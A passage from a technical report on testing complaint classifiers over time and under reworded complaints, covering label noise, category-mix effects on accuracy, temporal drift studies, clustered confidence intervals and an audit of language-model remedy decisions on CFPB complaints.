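Some of the recorded labels may be wrong, and the share of wrong labels may have grown over time. When customers choose a category from a menu, a new menu can change how often they pick the wrong category. So someone should relabel a sample of complaints from before and after the cutoff, using one written set of definitions.

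The people labelling the complaints shouldn't see the recorded label, the classifier's label or the date. Two of them should label each complaint independently, and a third should settle disagreements. If two careful readers agree on only 85% of the complaints, a classifier that agrees with either of them on 84% has little room to improve.

Suppose a classifier matches 85% of the recorded labels before the cutoff and 78% after it, but matches 88% and 87% of the hand labels. The classifier's accuracy has barely changed, and the recorded labels have got worse. If agreement with the hand labels had also dropped by seven points, the tester would have to look for the cause in the texts or in the mix of cases. Hand labelling can also reveal concept shift. If the organisation has changed a definition, readers can label the sample under both the old and new rules, and the difference between the two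 sets of labels gives the size of the change.

Small categories need more than their natural share of this sample, and the tester can weight them back down when calculating an overall figure.

### Scoring each category and period

Accuracy is an average of the recalls, weighted by each category's share of the complaints. If π_c is the share of category c and r_c its recall, then

accuracy = Σ_c π_c · r_c

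The mix of complaint categories and the classifier's accuracy within each category can change at once. In this invented example, the main category grows from 60% to 88% of complaints, and the classifier becomes less accurate in every category.

| | Before the cutoff | After | After, at the old mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the main category | 60% | 88% | 60% |
| Recall, main category | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
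| Recall, all other complaints | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Accuracy rises by two points because the easy category has grown. The last column, which combines the new recalls with the old shares, shows that the classifier's decline lowered accuracy by about seven points, while the change in the mix raised it by about nine. Among complaints outside the main category, the share with a wrong label has risen from one in four to two in five. If total intake had grown from 10,000 to 40,000 over the same time, the number of those mislabelled complaints would have nearly doubled, from 1,000 to 1,920.

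An organisation that tracks only accuracy would see no reason to look further. It should report recall for every category each month or quarter, with the number of complaints behind each figure. It should report precision, the share of complaints given a label that belong under it, in the same way, because precision also changes with the mix of complaints.

### Complaints that contain new terms

Recall can be high in every category even when the classifier does poorly on complaints with new terms, since these may make up a small part of each category. The tester can list the words and word pairs that never occur in the training complaints, then separately score the later complaints that contain them.

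In *Building for Tomorrow* (2022), Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga found that about 60% of each year's vocabulary in two collections of tweets appeared in no other year. Most new words aren't interesting, and many will be misspellings or names. Requiring a term to occur in, say, 20 later complaints from different template families removes most of these but keeps terms such as the name of a new payment app.

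Complaints that name the new app should be compared with others in the same category. If the complaints that name it are mostly about fraud, and fraud is hard to classify anyway, the name might not be the reason the classifier has low recall on them. A tester can check by replacing the new name with an old one, such as "PayPal", and running the classifier again. If the label becomes correct, the name caused the error.

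### Repeating the test at several cutoffs

One cutoff gives one result, and the months after it may have been unusual. With rolling cutoffs, the tester trains a model on everything up to the end of 2022, another on everything up to the end of 2023, and so on, and scores each on all the periods that follow. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, arrange such scores in a grid that they call a temporal drift matrix:

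M_ij = the score on period j of a model trained on all data up to period i

On the diagonal, where i = j, the model faces held-out examples from the last period it trained on. Cells with j > i are tests on the future. The average score at a gap of ℓ periods,

F(ℓ) = mean over i of M_(i, i+ℓ)

gives a curve of how performance changes as the model ages. The curve is least reliable at its far end, because only the earliest cutoffs have many later periods to test on.

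Periods often differ in difficulty, but the obvious measure of decline, a model's diagonal score minus its future score, assumes that they don't. One of Holzinger and Colletti's image models, trained on school portraits up to 1978 to tell male from female, scored 85.9% on portraits from 1978 and averaged 91.4% on those from later years, evidently because the later ones were easier.

Comparing models on the same period also helps. Suppose a model trained on complaints through 2023 scores 0.85 on complaints from 2023 and 0.80 on those from 2025, while a model trained through 2025 scores 0.81 on held-out complaints from 2025. Retraining would recover about one point of the five-point drop, and the rest comes from 2025 being a harder year. The newer model was also trained on more data, so that one point may overstate the effect of the older model's age.

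### Intervals when complaints share a source

Standard confidence intervals assume that each complaint is an independent piece of evidence. Copies of one letter aren't, because a classifier will usually get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. If families have m members each, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two members of the same family, the variance of the estimated accuracy grows by a factor of about

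1 + (m − 1)ρ

If a classifier has an accuracy of 0.80 on 1,000 test complaints, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about ±2.5 percentage points. But if the complaints are 50 letters with 20 copies each, and the classifier always gets all copies of a letter right or all of them wrong, the correlation between copies (ρ) is 1 and the test has only 50 independent results. The interval is then about ±11 points.

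Real families vary in size, so resampling is easier than a formula. The tester treats every family as one unit, with an original complaint counting as a family of one. If the test set has 600 families, the tester draws 600 at random with replacement, takes all the members of each and calculates the recall. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works badly if one letter makes up a large part of the test set, in which case it's better to report that letter on its own line.

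Such an interval accounts for random variation in which complaints fell in the test period, but not for the possibility that next year will differ from this one. The spread of results across rolling cutoffs gives some idea of how much results change over time, though the models share much of their training data and so aren't independent.

### How other text classifiers have aged

Most of the evidence on how classifiers age comes from reviews, social media posts and scientific abstracts. It is useful for judging which types of model keep performing well on later text, but less useful for predicting how many points a complaint classifier will lose.

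Holzinger and Colletti tested text models on two tasks. For the first, they split 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023 into half-year periods and had the models predict each review's star rating, from one to five. They measured squared error averaged over the five ratings, so lower is better. They trained their smaller models on the reviews, using word vectors from RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. Their "frozen" encoders were whole pretrained transformers with fixed weights, and they trained only a final layer on the task.

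| Model | Error, same period | Error, later periods | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Small recurrent network, which reads words in order | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Network on averaged word vectors | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Frozen DeBERTa-v3 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that fit their own period best degrade fastest, and that the ranking reverses far enough into the future. The results on the reviews support the first claim well, but the second less well. Averaged over all cutoffs, the small transformer still had the lowest error on later reviews, while DeBERTa-v3 declined least but still had a higher error. The recurrent networks did fall behind the averaging networks when both were trained only on the first half of 2014, with average later errors of 1.10 and 0.99, but they were ahead again by the 2017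 cutoff. An organisation choosing a classifier should therefore compare later scores directly, since a model can decline little just because it was never very good.

The other task was to sort scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random abstract from a subject above a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 50%. The models that learned from the abstracts started at about 97% to 98% and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points on average, whatever their design. DeBERTa-v3, the steadiest model on the reviews, lost 6.5 points, so no type of model held up best on both tasks.

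Sorting abstracts by subject resembles sorting complaints by product, so losses on complaints may be similarly small, but a classifier that must choose one label could lose more than AUC shows, because AUC ignores thresholds. The RoBERTa vectors also date from 2019, so a model "trained to 2008" had indirect access to later vocabulary, which Holzinger and Colletti suggest as a reason for the small decline. They didn't test word-count models, fine-tuned transformers or prompted large language models, which together cover most of what organisations use for complaints.

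*Predict the Future from the Past* (Guo, Hu and Yang, 2023) tested models, including fine-tuned transformers, on 418,893 posts from 2014 to 2016 on StockTwits, a social network for investors. Users had marked their own posts as optimistic or pessimistic about a stock. For each month, the researchers trained models on data up to that month, then tested them on held-out posts from the same month and from the next one. They measured F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and averaged it over the two classes. The transformer BERT had the following results.

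| Training data for BERT | F1, same month | F1, next month | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All months so far | 67.4 | 66.2 | 1.2 |
| Latest month only | 72.5 | 67.8 | 4.7 |
| Previous month's model, updated on the latest month | 79.1 | 75.8 | 3.3 |

The classifier with the smallest drop again had the lowest later score. Most of the loss was in the rarer class, pessimistic posts. With monthly updates, BERT's F1 fell by nearly six points on pessimistic posts and by about one point on optimistic ones. Balancing the classes in training didn't remove the gap. Urgent complaints are also rare, so recall on them may fall while the overall figure hardly changes.

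Logistic regression lost only 1.2 points when trained on all the data, but it ended up at 61.2. The large language model GPT-3.5, given two labelled examples in its prompt, scored slightly higher on the next month (67.5) than on the same month (66.4). Guo and colleagues warn that its training text probably covered the test period. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so its results are little evidence of how current models would perform.

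The losses occurred partly because the models relied on words with no lasting connection to the label. The 30 most influential words in the logistic regression included the company names "caterpillar" and "kellogg". If investors like a company one month and dislike it the next, its name becomes misleading. Complaint classifiers can likewise come to rely on a bank's name when most complaints about that bank happen to concern one product.

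#### A remedy that keeps old models

Guo and colleagues also tried to reduce the loss without retraining. They trained a detector to recognise posts that an older model gets wrong but a model from the same period as the posts gets right. When the detector flags a new post, the system combines the predictions of the last three monthly models, using weights learned from earlier months. Otherwise it uses only the latest model's prediction.

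On posts from July 2015 to December 2016, this cut the drop for BERT from 2.05 to 1.42 points, and the drops for two other transformers by roughly a fifth and a third. F1 on the next month rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The detector flagged 86% of the posts that BERT would get wrong, but only 23% of its flags were correct. These false alarms did little harm here because the combined models usually gave a reasonable answer anyway, but they would be a much bigger problem if each flag sent a complaint to a human reader.

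Two alternatives did worse. Masking the words whose influence varied most from month to month lowered BERT's F1 on the next month by about two points, and adding training posts with key words replaced by their opposites lowered it by about three. An organisation that keeps its old models could use the three-model method, but it would need labelled complaints from several months to train the detector. Nobody seems to have tried the method on complaints.

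#### Earlier findings

Researchers had known for some time that random splits make a classifier look better than it is. *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (2022) cites work by Chalkidis and Søgaard, who found that random splits consistently overestimated performance on later texts when each text could have several labels. The size of the overestimate depends on the subject.

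Alkhalifa and colleagues trained models on single years of data and tested them on each of the other years, keeping the amount of data and the balance of labels the same in every year. On tweets about gender equality, BERT lost more than 10% of its score when the test set was five years newer than the training set. The loss was smaller on general tweets labelled by sentiment. On Amazon book reviews from 2000 to 2018, scores on later years stayed level or rose slightly, apparently because the vocabulary of the reviews was shrinking.

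The type of model made less difference than the data. Pretrained transformers scored higher than older word embeddings, and RoBERTa did best overall, but the scores of support vector machines, logistic regression and neural networks all fell in much the same way over time. The model that scored highest on complaints from its own year usually scored highest on later ones too. This does not fit well with the reversal that Holzinger and Colletti describe, though it agrees with most of the averages in their results.

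Alkhalifa and colleagues also tried to estimate the decline before any later labels exist. Their best measure was a familiarity score, which divides the number of different words that the later texts share with the training texts by the number found only in the later texts. If the later texts contain 8,000 different words and 6,000 of them occur in training, the score is 3. The score's correlation with the models' performance was between 0.49 and 0.58 on the three collections, which is strong enough to help decide which months to label first but too weak to replace labelling.

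A classifier's performance needn't decline steadily, either. *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment* (2020) followed classifiers of opinions about vaccines and found that all of them returned to their initial performance in autumn 2019. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) describes outdated classifiers of vaccine opinions whose performance suddenly fell by about 20% in early 2020, when the pandemic became world news. A bank failure or a data breach could cause a similar drop in a complaint classifier's performance, which a test that ended the month before would not detect.

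### The evidence on complaints themselves

Only one published out-of-time result on complaints seems to exist. Wang and colleagues used 176,942 CFPB complaints about checking and savings accounts to predict which ones ended in monetary relief. They trained boosted trees on the earliest 80% and tested them on the latest 20%. With tf-idf features alone, the AUC was 0.69. It rose to 0.78 when they added topics, features such as the largest dollar amount mentioned, and the names of the company and the state.

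These figures show that a model trained on older complaints can still rank newer ones better than chance. They don't show how much performance the model lost over time, because Wang and colleagues didn't run the same models on a random split. A tester can't estimate that loss by comparing these figures with random-split results from other studies, because those studies used different complaints and measures.

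The extra features could also become less reliable over time. The most important feature was whether the company was Bank of America, which paid relief in roughly 30% to 50% of cases throughout. JPMorgan Chase paid it in about 35% to 45% of cases in the early years but in fewer than 15% recently. A model that had learned the old rate would overestimate the chance of relief for the company's newer complaints. The AUC of 0.78 reflects any ranking errors this caused, but AUC doesn't measure whether about 40% of complaints given a 40% chance of relief still receive it.

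There seems to be no published comparison of random and out-of-time splits for product, issue or urgency labels. The results on abstracts suggest that a product classifier might lose only a few points, and those on StockTwits suggest that a classifier that depends on tone or rare cases could lose more. Both are guesses, but an organisation that has kept its complaints with their dates can test them in-house.

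### The end of published narratives

Testing on later complaints has become harder for people outside the CFPB. On 14 August 2026, the agency stopped publishing complaint narratives and the charts based on its complaint data. In its announcement, it called the narratives unverified and one-sided, and said that publishing them had brought little benefit while confusing consumers and needlessly harming companies' reputations. The law had never required the agency to publish them.

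Companies had made similar objections for years. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026), consumer groups and some politicians routinely treated complaints as if someone had checked them. American Banker reported that consumer advocates regard the public complaints as a key tool for holding financial institutions to account. The CFPB's objections matter less for testing a classifier, which will have to label a complaint about a missing payment even if the account is one-sided or untrue.

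The old narratives remain public, and the CFPB is moving them to its reading room for records released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law on access to government documents. It will also keep collecting complaints, sharing them with other regulators and disclosing some data in response to FOIA requests. The CFPB doesn't specify in its announcement whether the reading-room files keep each narrative together with its date, product and issue. An out-of-time test requires those fields, or a complaint number to look them up by.

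If the fields survive, researchers can still place cutoffs anywhere in the old data and measure how classifiers' performance changed between, say, 2018 and 2025. A fixed archive even has an advantage, because the old database changed daily and researchers had to save their own copies so that others could check their results. *HiClass* (2021), which describes a software library for sorting items into nested categories, based a benchmark on a dated snapshot of the complaints that was available on request. Anyone who builds a test set now should likewise record which files it came from and keep a copy, in case the reading room is reorganised.

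But the public data can no longer supply new wording. A classifier could do well on every narrative in the archive and still fail on the wording of complaints written in 2027, and only the organisations that receive those complaints could find out. The archive will also become a poorer test of language models, since developers can include it in their training text, as may have happened with the StockTwits posts and GPT-3.5. To test a classifier on current wording, a bank or regulator will have to set aside its own recent complaints, label a sample of them and keep them away from whoever trains the model.

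## Testing with reworded complaints that keep the facts

A classifier's recall may fall on later complaints because the wording is new or because the cases are harder. A tester can separate these causes by rewording complaints without changing the facts, then checking whether the classifier's labels change. The tester can also try wording that no customer has used yet, so an organisation can run this test before it has any complaints newer than its classifier.

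### Choosing complaints and writing new versions

The complaints should come from outside the classifier's training set. A model may have memorised the labels of its training complaints, which would make it look worse on the rewrites by comparison. One complaint from each template family is enough. Small categories need extra complaints, and so do pairs of categories that careful readers confuse, because flips are most likely there.

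If a classifier's label flips on 4% of pairs, a test with one rewrite of each of 100 complaints will find about four flips, and the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate will run from about 2% to 10%. With 500 complaints, the interval narrows to about 3% to 6%. Writing more versions of the same 100 complaints helps less than adding new complaints, since a clear-cut complaint will probably keep its label in every version.

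Changing one feature at a time makes it easier to see which feature causes the flips. Suppose the original complaint is "On 3 March my bank paid out $400 from my account. I never agreed to this payment. Please return the money."

| Feature | Rewrite |
| --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | "On 3 March my bank disbursed $400 from my account. I never consented to this transaction. Please refund the money." |
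| Grammar | "on 3 march my bank payed out 400$ from my acount i never agreed to this payment please return the money" |
| Tone | "On 3 March my bank paid out $400 from my account. I NEVER agreed to this payment! Give me my money back!" |
| Length | "On 3 March my bank paid out $400 from my account without my agreement. Please return it." |
| Order | "Please return my $400. I never agreed to the payment that my bank made from my account on 3 March." |

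It's easy to change a fact by accident when rewording a complaint. "I don't remember agreeing to this payment" is less certain than the original, and "a thief took $400" adds a theft. Testers also need to decide in advance whether the tone can change, because distress may be relevant to an urgency label even when it's irrelevant to the product label.

People can write the reworded complaints from a list of facts, which gives the most natural text but takes time. Most researchers use a language model instead. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, audited AI decisions on CFPB complaints and told the rewriting models to keep the same amounts, dates, names and desired remedy, and not to add or remove claims of bank error. It's best to use at least two rewriting models, because each has its own style, which may affect the classifier's output. *AI evaluators favor job applications written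 by certain AI models* (2026) reports such a preference regardless of the candidates' quality.

The person writing the versions shouldn't see the classifier's labels, or the test could turn into a search for wordings that fool it.

### Checking that the facts survived

A program can compare the amounts and dates in the two versions, but a person has to check that the rewording hasn't changed who did what, the order of events, how certain the writer is or what the writer wants.

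In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models choose what to protect, two judges checked each rewritten question, and the researchers dropped any that either judge rejected on any criterion. They tested the models on the 262 rewrites that passed. They also read 50 rewrites themselves and found none that changed the meaning. They didn't repair rejected rewrites or use the tested models' answers to decide which ones to keep. Complaint testers should also select rewrites without using the classifier's answers. If they inspect only the pairs that the classifier labeled differently, they will remove doubtful pairs from that group but keep equally doubtful pairs that got the same label, which makes the classifier look more stable than it is.

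Experts can also label the rewrites directly. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on medical triage, using cases rewritten to sound more emotional or more uncertain, or to change or remove the patient's gender. Three physicians judged each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. When the researchers repeated their analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same for both versions, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, fell by 13.0.

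The physicians' accuracy hardly changed on those cases, but this is weak evidence that people are steadier, because the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians' decisions were stable. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged decision doesn't prove two texts are equivalent, but checking for one does rule out rewrites that would lead experts to a different answer. A complaints team can run the same check by having staff label the rewrites without seeing the originals.

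### Measuring the results

Suppose two classifiers each label ten versions of each of 100 complaints, and each gets 90% of the 1,000 texts right. Classifier A gives all ten versions of ten complaints the same wrong label. Classifier B gets one version of every complaint wrong.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Flip rate, all pairs of versions | 0% | 20% |
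| Complaints right in every version | 90% | 0% |

Classifier A has trouble with certain complaints, whoever writes them. Classifier B could fail anyone who happens to choose the wrong words. If xᵢᵥ is version v of complaint i, and yᵢ is its correct label, then

share right in every version = (1/n) Σᵢ Πᵥ 1[f(xᵢᵥ) = yᵢ]

The product Πᵥ equals 1 for a complaint only if every version of it gets the correct label. The share of complaints that meet this standard can't rise as the tester adds versions, so it can't be interpreted without the number of versions. The flip rate also needs a definition, because a tester can compare each rewrite with the original or compare every pair of versions.

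A flip can lower or raise accuracy. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that language models often get a question right and an equivalent one wrong, but also often do the reverse. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two small models each changed about 19.5% of their answers under the same kind of rewording. One lost 6 points of accuracy, while the other lost 8 because more of its flips went from right to wrong.

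The gap between two writing styles is the share of complaints that get a certain label in one style minus the share of the same complaints that get it in the other. Because each complaint appears in both styles, differences between the complaints themselves cancel out. To compute the confidence interval, the tester should resample whole complaints, keeping all versions of each together, as with template families.

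If the classifier gives probabilities, the tester should record how far they move as well as whether the label changes. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a study of medical allocation decisions, one model's probabilities shifted more than any other model's when a patient was a caregiver, yet only 19% of its decisions flipped. Many of its probabilities had started too far below the threshold to cross it. A team that later lowered its threshold might find many more flips.

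### Behavioural checklists

Random rewrites can miss a specific weakness, such as trouble with negation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method adapted from software testing. The tester lists the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation, misspellings, names and the order of events, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. A minimum functionality test uses simple texts with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, and a directional test makes a change that should affect it in a known way.

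Here are three examples for complaints.

| Test | Text | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum functionality: negation | "This isn't fraud. I paid the bill twice by mistake." | Not fraud |
| Invariance: vocabulary | "I never agreed to this payment" becomes "I didn't OK this payment" | Same label |
| Directional: relevant fact | "My heating is off" becomes "My heating is off and my baby is three weeks old" | Urgency doesn't fall |

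An energy supplier that treats households with infants as urgent could use the last test. Like other directional tests that change a relevant fact, it's a positive control. But a classifier that labels every complaint "routine" would pass it, so the tester should include some cases where the label must become more urgent.

Invariance and directional tests don't need hand labels, because the tester only compares two outputs. They can expose weaknesses that an accuracy score misses. Ribeiro and colleagues found that Google's commercial sentiment model failed 76.4% of their simple negation tests, and that changing a place name changed its output in 20.8% of cases. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people who didn't, and found almost three times as many bugs. The models date from 2019, so those failure rates don't measure how current models perform. The rates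 also depend on which sentences the tester wrote, so they don't estimate how many real complaints a classifier will mislabel.

The method also works for language models. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) applied tests of this kind to models that get their instructions and examples in a prompt. According to *AutoTestForge* (2025), researchers have adapted CheckList for hate speech, clinical text and 12 types of language, but such methods still depend heavily on people. For complaints, people mostly have to decide which facts matter, which requires knowing the organisation's rules.

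### Priest's audit of 36 writing styles

Priest's is the most thorough test of this kind on complaints. The systems had to choose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a monetary one. Choosing a remedy depends more on judgement than assigning a product label does.

Priest took narratives from the CFPB database and had two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, rewrite each in 36 styles. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place (urban, suburban and rural), two education levels and three levels of socioeconomic status. After exploratory work on 2,000 complaints, Priest registered the main hypotheses and tested them once on 72,000 rewrites of 1,000 new complaints.

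GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini also made the remedy decisions, each on its own rewrites. The third system, Jev, made them on both sets of rewrites. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each option and no text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) placed it eighth of 15 language-model judges on public benchmarks, 1.7 points behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship. Priest set Jev's threshold so that it awarded money as often as the GPT model did on the same texts.

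#### Small gaps and unstable decisions

The systems tended to give slightly more generous remedies to complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people. Whether the writer sounded urban or rural made no detectable difference. On the 1,000 held-out complaints, the largest gap in the share of monetary remedies was GPT-4o-mini's gap between college and high-school styles, at 0.47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.83).

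GPT-4o-mini awarded money in only 8.6% of cases, so a gap of half a percentage point meant about 5% fewer awards for the high-school styles than for the college styles. When Priest pooled all 3,000 complaints, GPT-4o-mini's gap between high and low socioeconomic status was 0.84 points, or about 8% fewer awards for the low-status styles, and the interval reached 1.11 points. This calculation came after the main results, so it's less secure, but it's a reason not to treat "within 0.5 points" as a firm limit.

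Individual decisions varied much more. The last column here is calculated from Priest's figures.

| System | Monetary awards | Two versions get different monetary decisions | Complaints with any disagreement in 36 versions | Chance that an award disappears in another version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% | 28% |
| Jev | 8.6–11.4% | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% | 11–19% |

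The 3.8% flip rate covers all complaints, and a large majority of them never get money in any style. A complaint that does get money from GPT-4o-mini has about a 22% chance of losing it in another randomly chosen style. The first version gets money in 8.6% of ordered pairs, and in 1.9% the first gets money and the second doesn't, so the chance is 1.9 divided by 8.6, or 0.22. Testers should calculate this figure whenever the important label is rare.

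An audit that compares only average outcomes can miss unstable decisions, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 1,000 complaints are each written in both style A and style B. If 21 win money only in style A and 17 only in style B, the averages differ by 0.4 percentage points, even though the decision changes for 38 complaints, or 3.8%.

GPT-5-mini is newer than GPT-4o-mini but was probably the less stable judge. Its rewrites don't seem to explain its higher flip rate, since Jev was more stable on those rewrites than on GPT-4o-mini's.

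#### Repeats, option order and paraphrase

A flip between two styles doesn't prove that style caused it. The model might give a different answer to the same text on a second run, the order of the options might matter, or any rewording might have had the same effect. Priest measured all three with Jev, using the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities p and q:

TV = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

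If the three remedies go from probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1.

| What changes | Mean distance |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing: Jev scores the same text again | 0.021 |
| The options appear in reverse order | 0.058 |
| The rewriting model changes, but the style stays the same | 0.091 |
| The rewriting model and the style both change | 0.092 |

Two versions in different styles were hardly further apart than two in the same style. Without the third row, a tester might have attributed the whole 0.092 to the writer's apparent age or education.

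Priest also broke down the variation in Jev's probability of a monetary remedy across versions of the same complaint. About 47% came from which model had written the rewrite, and 12% from option order and random variation. Another 39% was specific to the individual rewrite, which is probably mostly paraphrase but could include style effects that only one rewriting model produces. Style effects that were consistent across both rewriting models accounted for 1.6%.

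That breakdown applies only to Jev. Priest reran GPT-4o-mini on identical texts within two days of the first run, and 2.8% of the remedies changed, although the model ran at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Some of those changes were presumably between no action and a non-monetary remedy, which don't count as monetary flips, but some of the flips in GPT-4o-mini's 3.8% would probably have happened without rewording. Priest seems not to have done a repeat run for GPT-5-mini, which had the highest flip rate. An organisation that tests a language model should classify every original at least twice and report the flip rate between those runs next to the one for rewrites.

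GPT-4o-mini's small gaps for education and socioeconomic status may have come from style, since they were associated mostly with vocabulary, grammar, politeness and organisation, and little with what the complaints said. The education gap was 0.053 steps on the three-step remedy scale where Jev could recognise the intended education level, and 0.009 where it couldn't. Rewriting every complaint into one standard style reduced some of these gaps but didn't make individual decisions more stable.

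#### Positive controls

Small style gaps would mean little if the systems ignored the text, so Priest also tested changes to the facts in 200 complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each complaint in two ways, adding a documented bank error with a dollar loss in one version and blaming the problem on the customer or on agreed terms in the other. GPT-4o-mini's share of monetary awards differed by 91.5 percentage points between the two versions. On the remedy scale, the effect of changing the facts was 49 times the system's largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini.

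GPT-5-mini had the highest ratio, 387, but also the highest flip rate, so the ratio alone doesn't show that it is the most reliable. The added bank error raised its remedies by 0.89 steps on average, compared with 1.17 for GPT-4o-mini. Its ratio was still higher because its average style gap was tiny, and an average gap can be tiny even when individual decisions flip.

The edits were also very obvious. A documented bank error, for example, is exactly what the prompt tells the model to look for. Multiplying every dollar amount by ten, which is less directly relevant, raised the GPT models' monetary awards by only 6 to 12 points. The edits that blamed the customer changed more than the facts, since they also made the complaints sound less confident and less coherent. A tester should add subtler controls, such as changing whether a customer reported a theft before or after a deadline.

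#### The fact audit

The rewriting models had instructions to keep every fact, and Priest checked whether they did. Two language models that had taken no part in the decisions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compared all 36 versions of 40 complaints with the originals. They flagged a change as material if a careful complaints handler could reasonably choose a different remedy because of it. To check that the two models could spot such changes, Priest included the edits from the positive controls, and the models flagged 99% and 98% of them.

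On the ordinary rewrites, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged material changes in 3.3% and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. At least one of them flagged 13.2%, but both flagged only 1.8%. They gave the same answer on 84.5% of the rewrites, which sounds respectable. But both auditors passed most rewrites, so chance alone would produce about 81.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.845 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) ≈ 0.16

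A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so 0.16 is poor. The true rate of material changes could be higher or lower than either auditor's figure, and no human reviewer settled the disagreements. Comparing the numbers in each complaint with those in its rewrite would have caught few of the flagged changes, since dollar amounts differed in only 0.3% of rewrites and years in 1.0%.

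Changed facts don't seem to explain most of the instability. When Priest removed every rewrite that either auditor had flagged or that had mismatched dollar amounts, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate on the audited complaints fell from 5.0% to 4.7%, and Jev's from 3.3% to 3.0%. With only 40 complaints, these figures are uncertain, and the data don't rule out that changed facts explain almost half of Jev's flips. When a rewrite flips a label, testers should therefore have a person read both versions before reporting the flip as an error.

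#### How far the results carry

Priest's paper is a preprint that hasn't yet been peer reviewed, though its code, prompts and results are public. Priest tested two small GPT models and one version of Jev. A larger model or a classifier fine-tuned on an organisation's own complaints might be more stable.

The styles were also a language model's imitation of how a young rural person or an older graduate writes. Real groups vary and overlap more, so the gaps for real complainants could be larger or smaller. Priest didn't vary race, gender, dialect or whether English was the writer's first language.

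The prompt told the systems that only about 3% of complaints end in monetary relief. They awarded money three or four times that often, but a different figure in the prompt might have changed both the awards and the flip rates. The study also had no correct remedies to compare the decisions with, so a flip shows that two decisions conflict but not which one was wrong. Priest didn't measure how often human complaint handlers would contradict themselves on the same rewrites. They might do so fairly often, because people in the experiments by Shin and colleagues were more willing to compensate a complaint after ChatGPT had edited it.

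The flip rate is probably lower for topic labels, because a mortgage complaint is usually recognisable as one in any style, whereas the choice between an apology and a refund can be close. The same probably applies when a hospital sorts complaints by ward, but less so when it sorts them by clinical urgency.

### Whether newer language models have solved the problem

Newer and larger language models seem to handle reworded complaints better than older or smaller ones, though not completely reliably. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Word-count models and older neural networks changed 15–17% of their predictions after rewording, and transformers changed fewer. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models were less sensitive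 to the wording of their prompts, and that fine-tuning and including worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity.

Some recent tests found no clear effect on some models. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested models on finding the step where an AI agent went wrong. Rewording that step reduced a trained classifier's accuracy from 100% to 95.8%, while Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) went from 58.6% to 58.9%. Claude was more stable, but the classifier was still far more accurate. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* also found no reliable average change in four models, but warns that other rewordings might cause one.

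Both results are averages, which can hide flipped decisions, as they did in Priest's audit. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), adding emotional stories to requests for approval didn't push several language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, towards either answer overall. Yet 194 of 6,734 decisions (2.9%) still changed, 88 from denial to approval and 106 the other way. The models ran with some randomness, so part of that 2.9% may be noise.

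Noise alone can change a model's verdict. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by repeating the same request, adding a meaningless string of characters to the instructions, or swapping the order of two arguments. The models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on average. The researchers had chosen items on which models were likely to be uncertain, so the rate on ordinary complaints should be lower.

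The newest models may do better. Li and colleagues had language models choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order of the answers. GPT-6 Astra changed its choice least often of the models tested. Jev changed 95 of 1,850 choices, about 5%, and was at least 90% confident in only three of those 95. If the same pattern holds for complaints, a tester could find many of the unstable classifications by checking those with low confidence.

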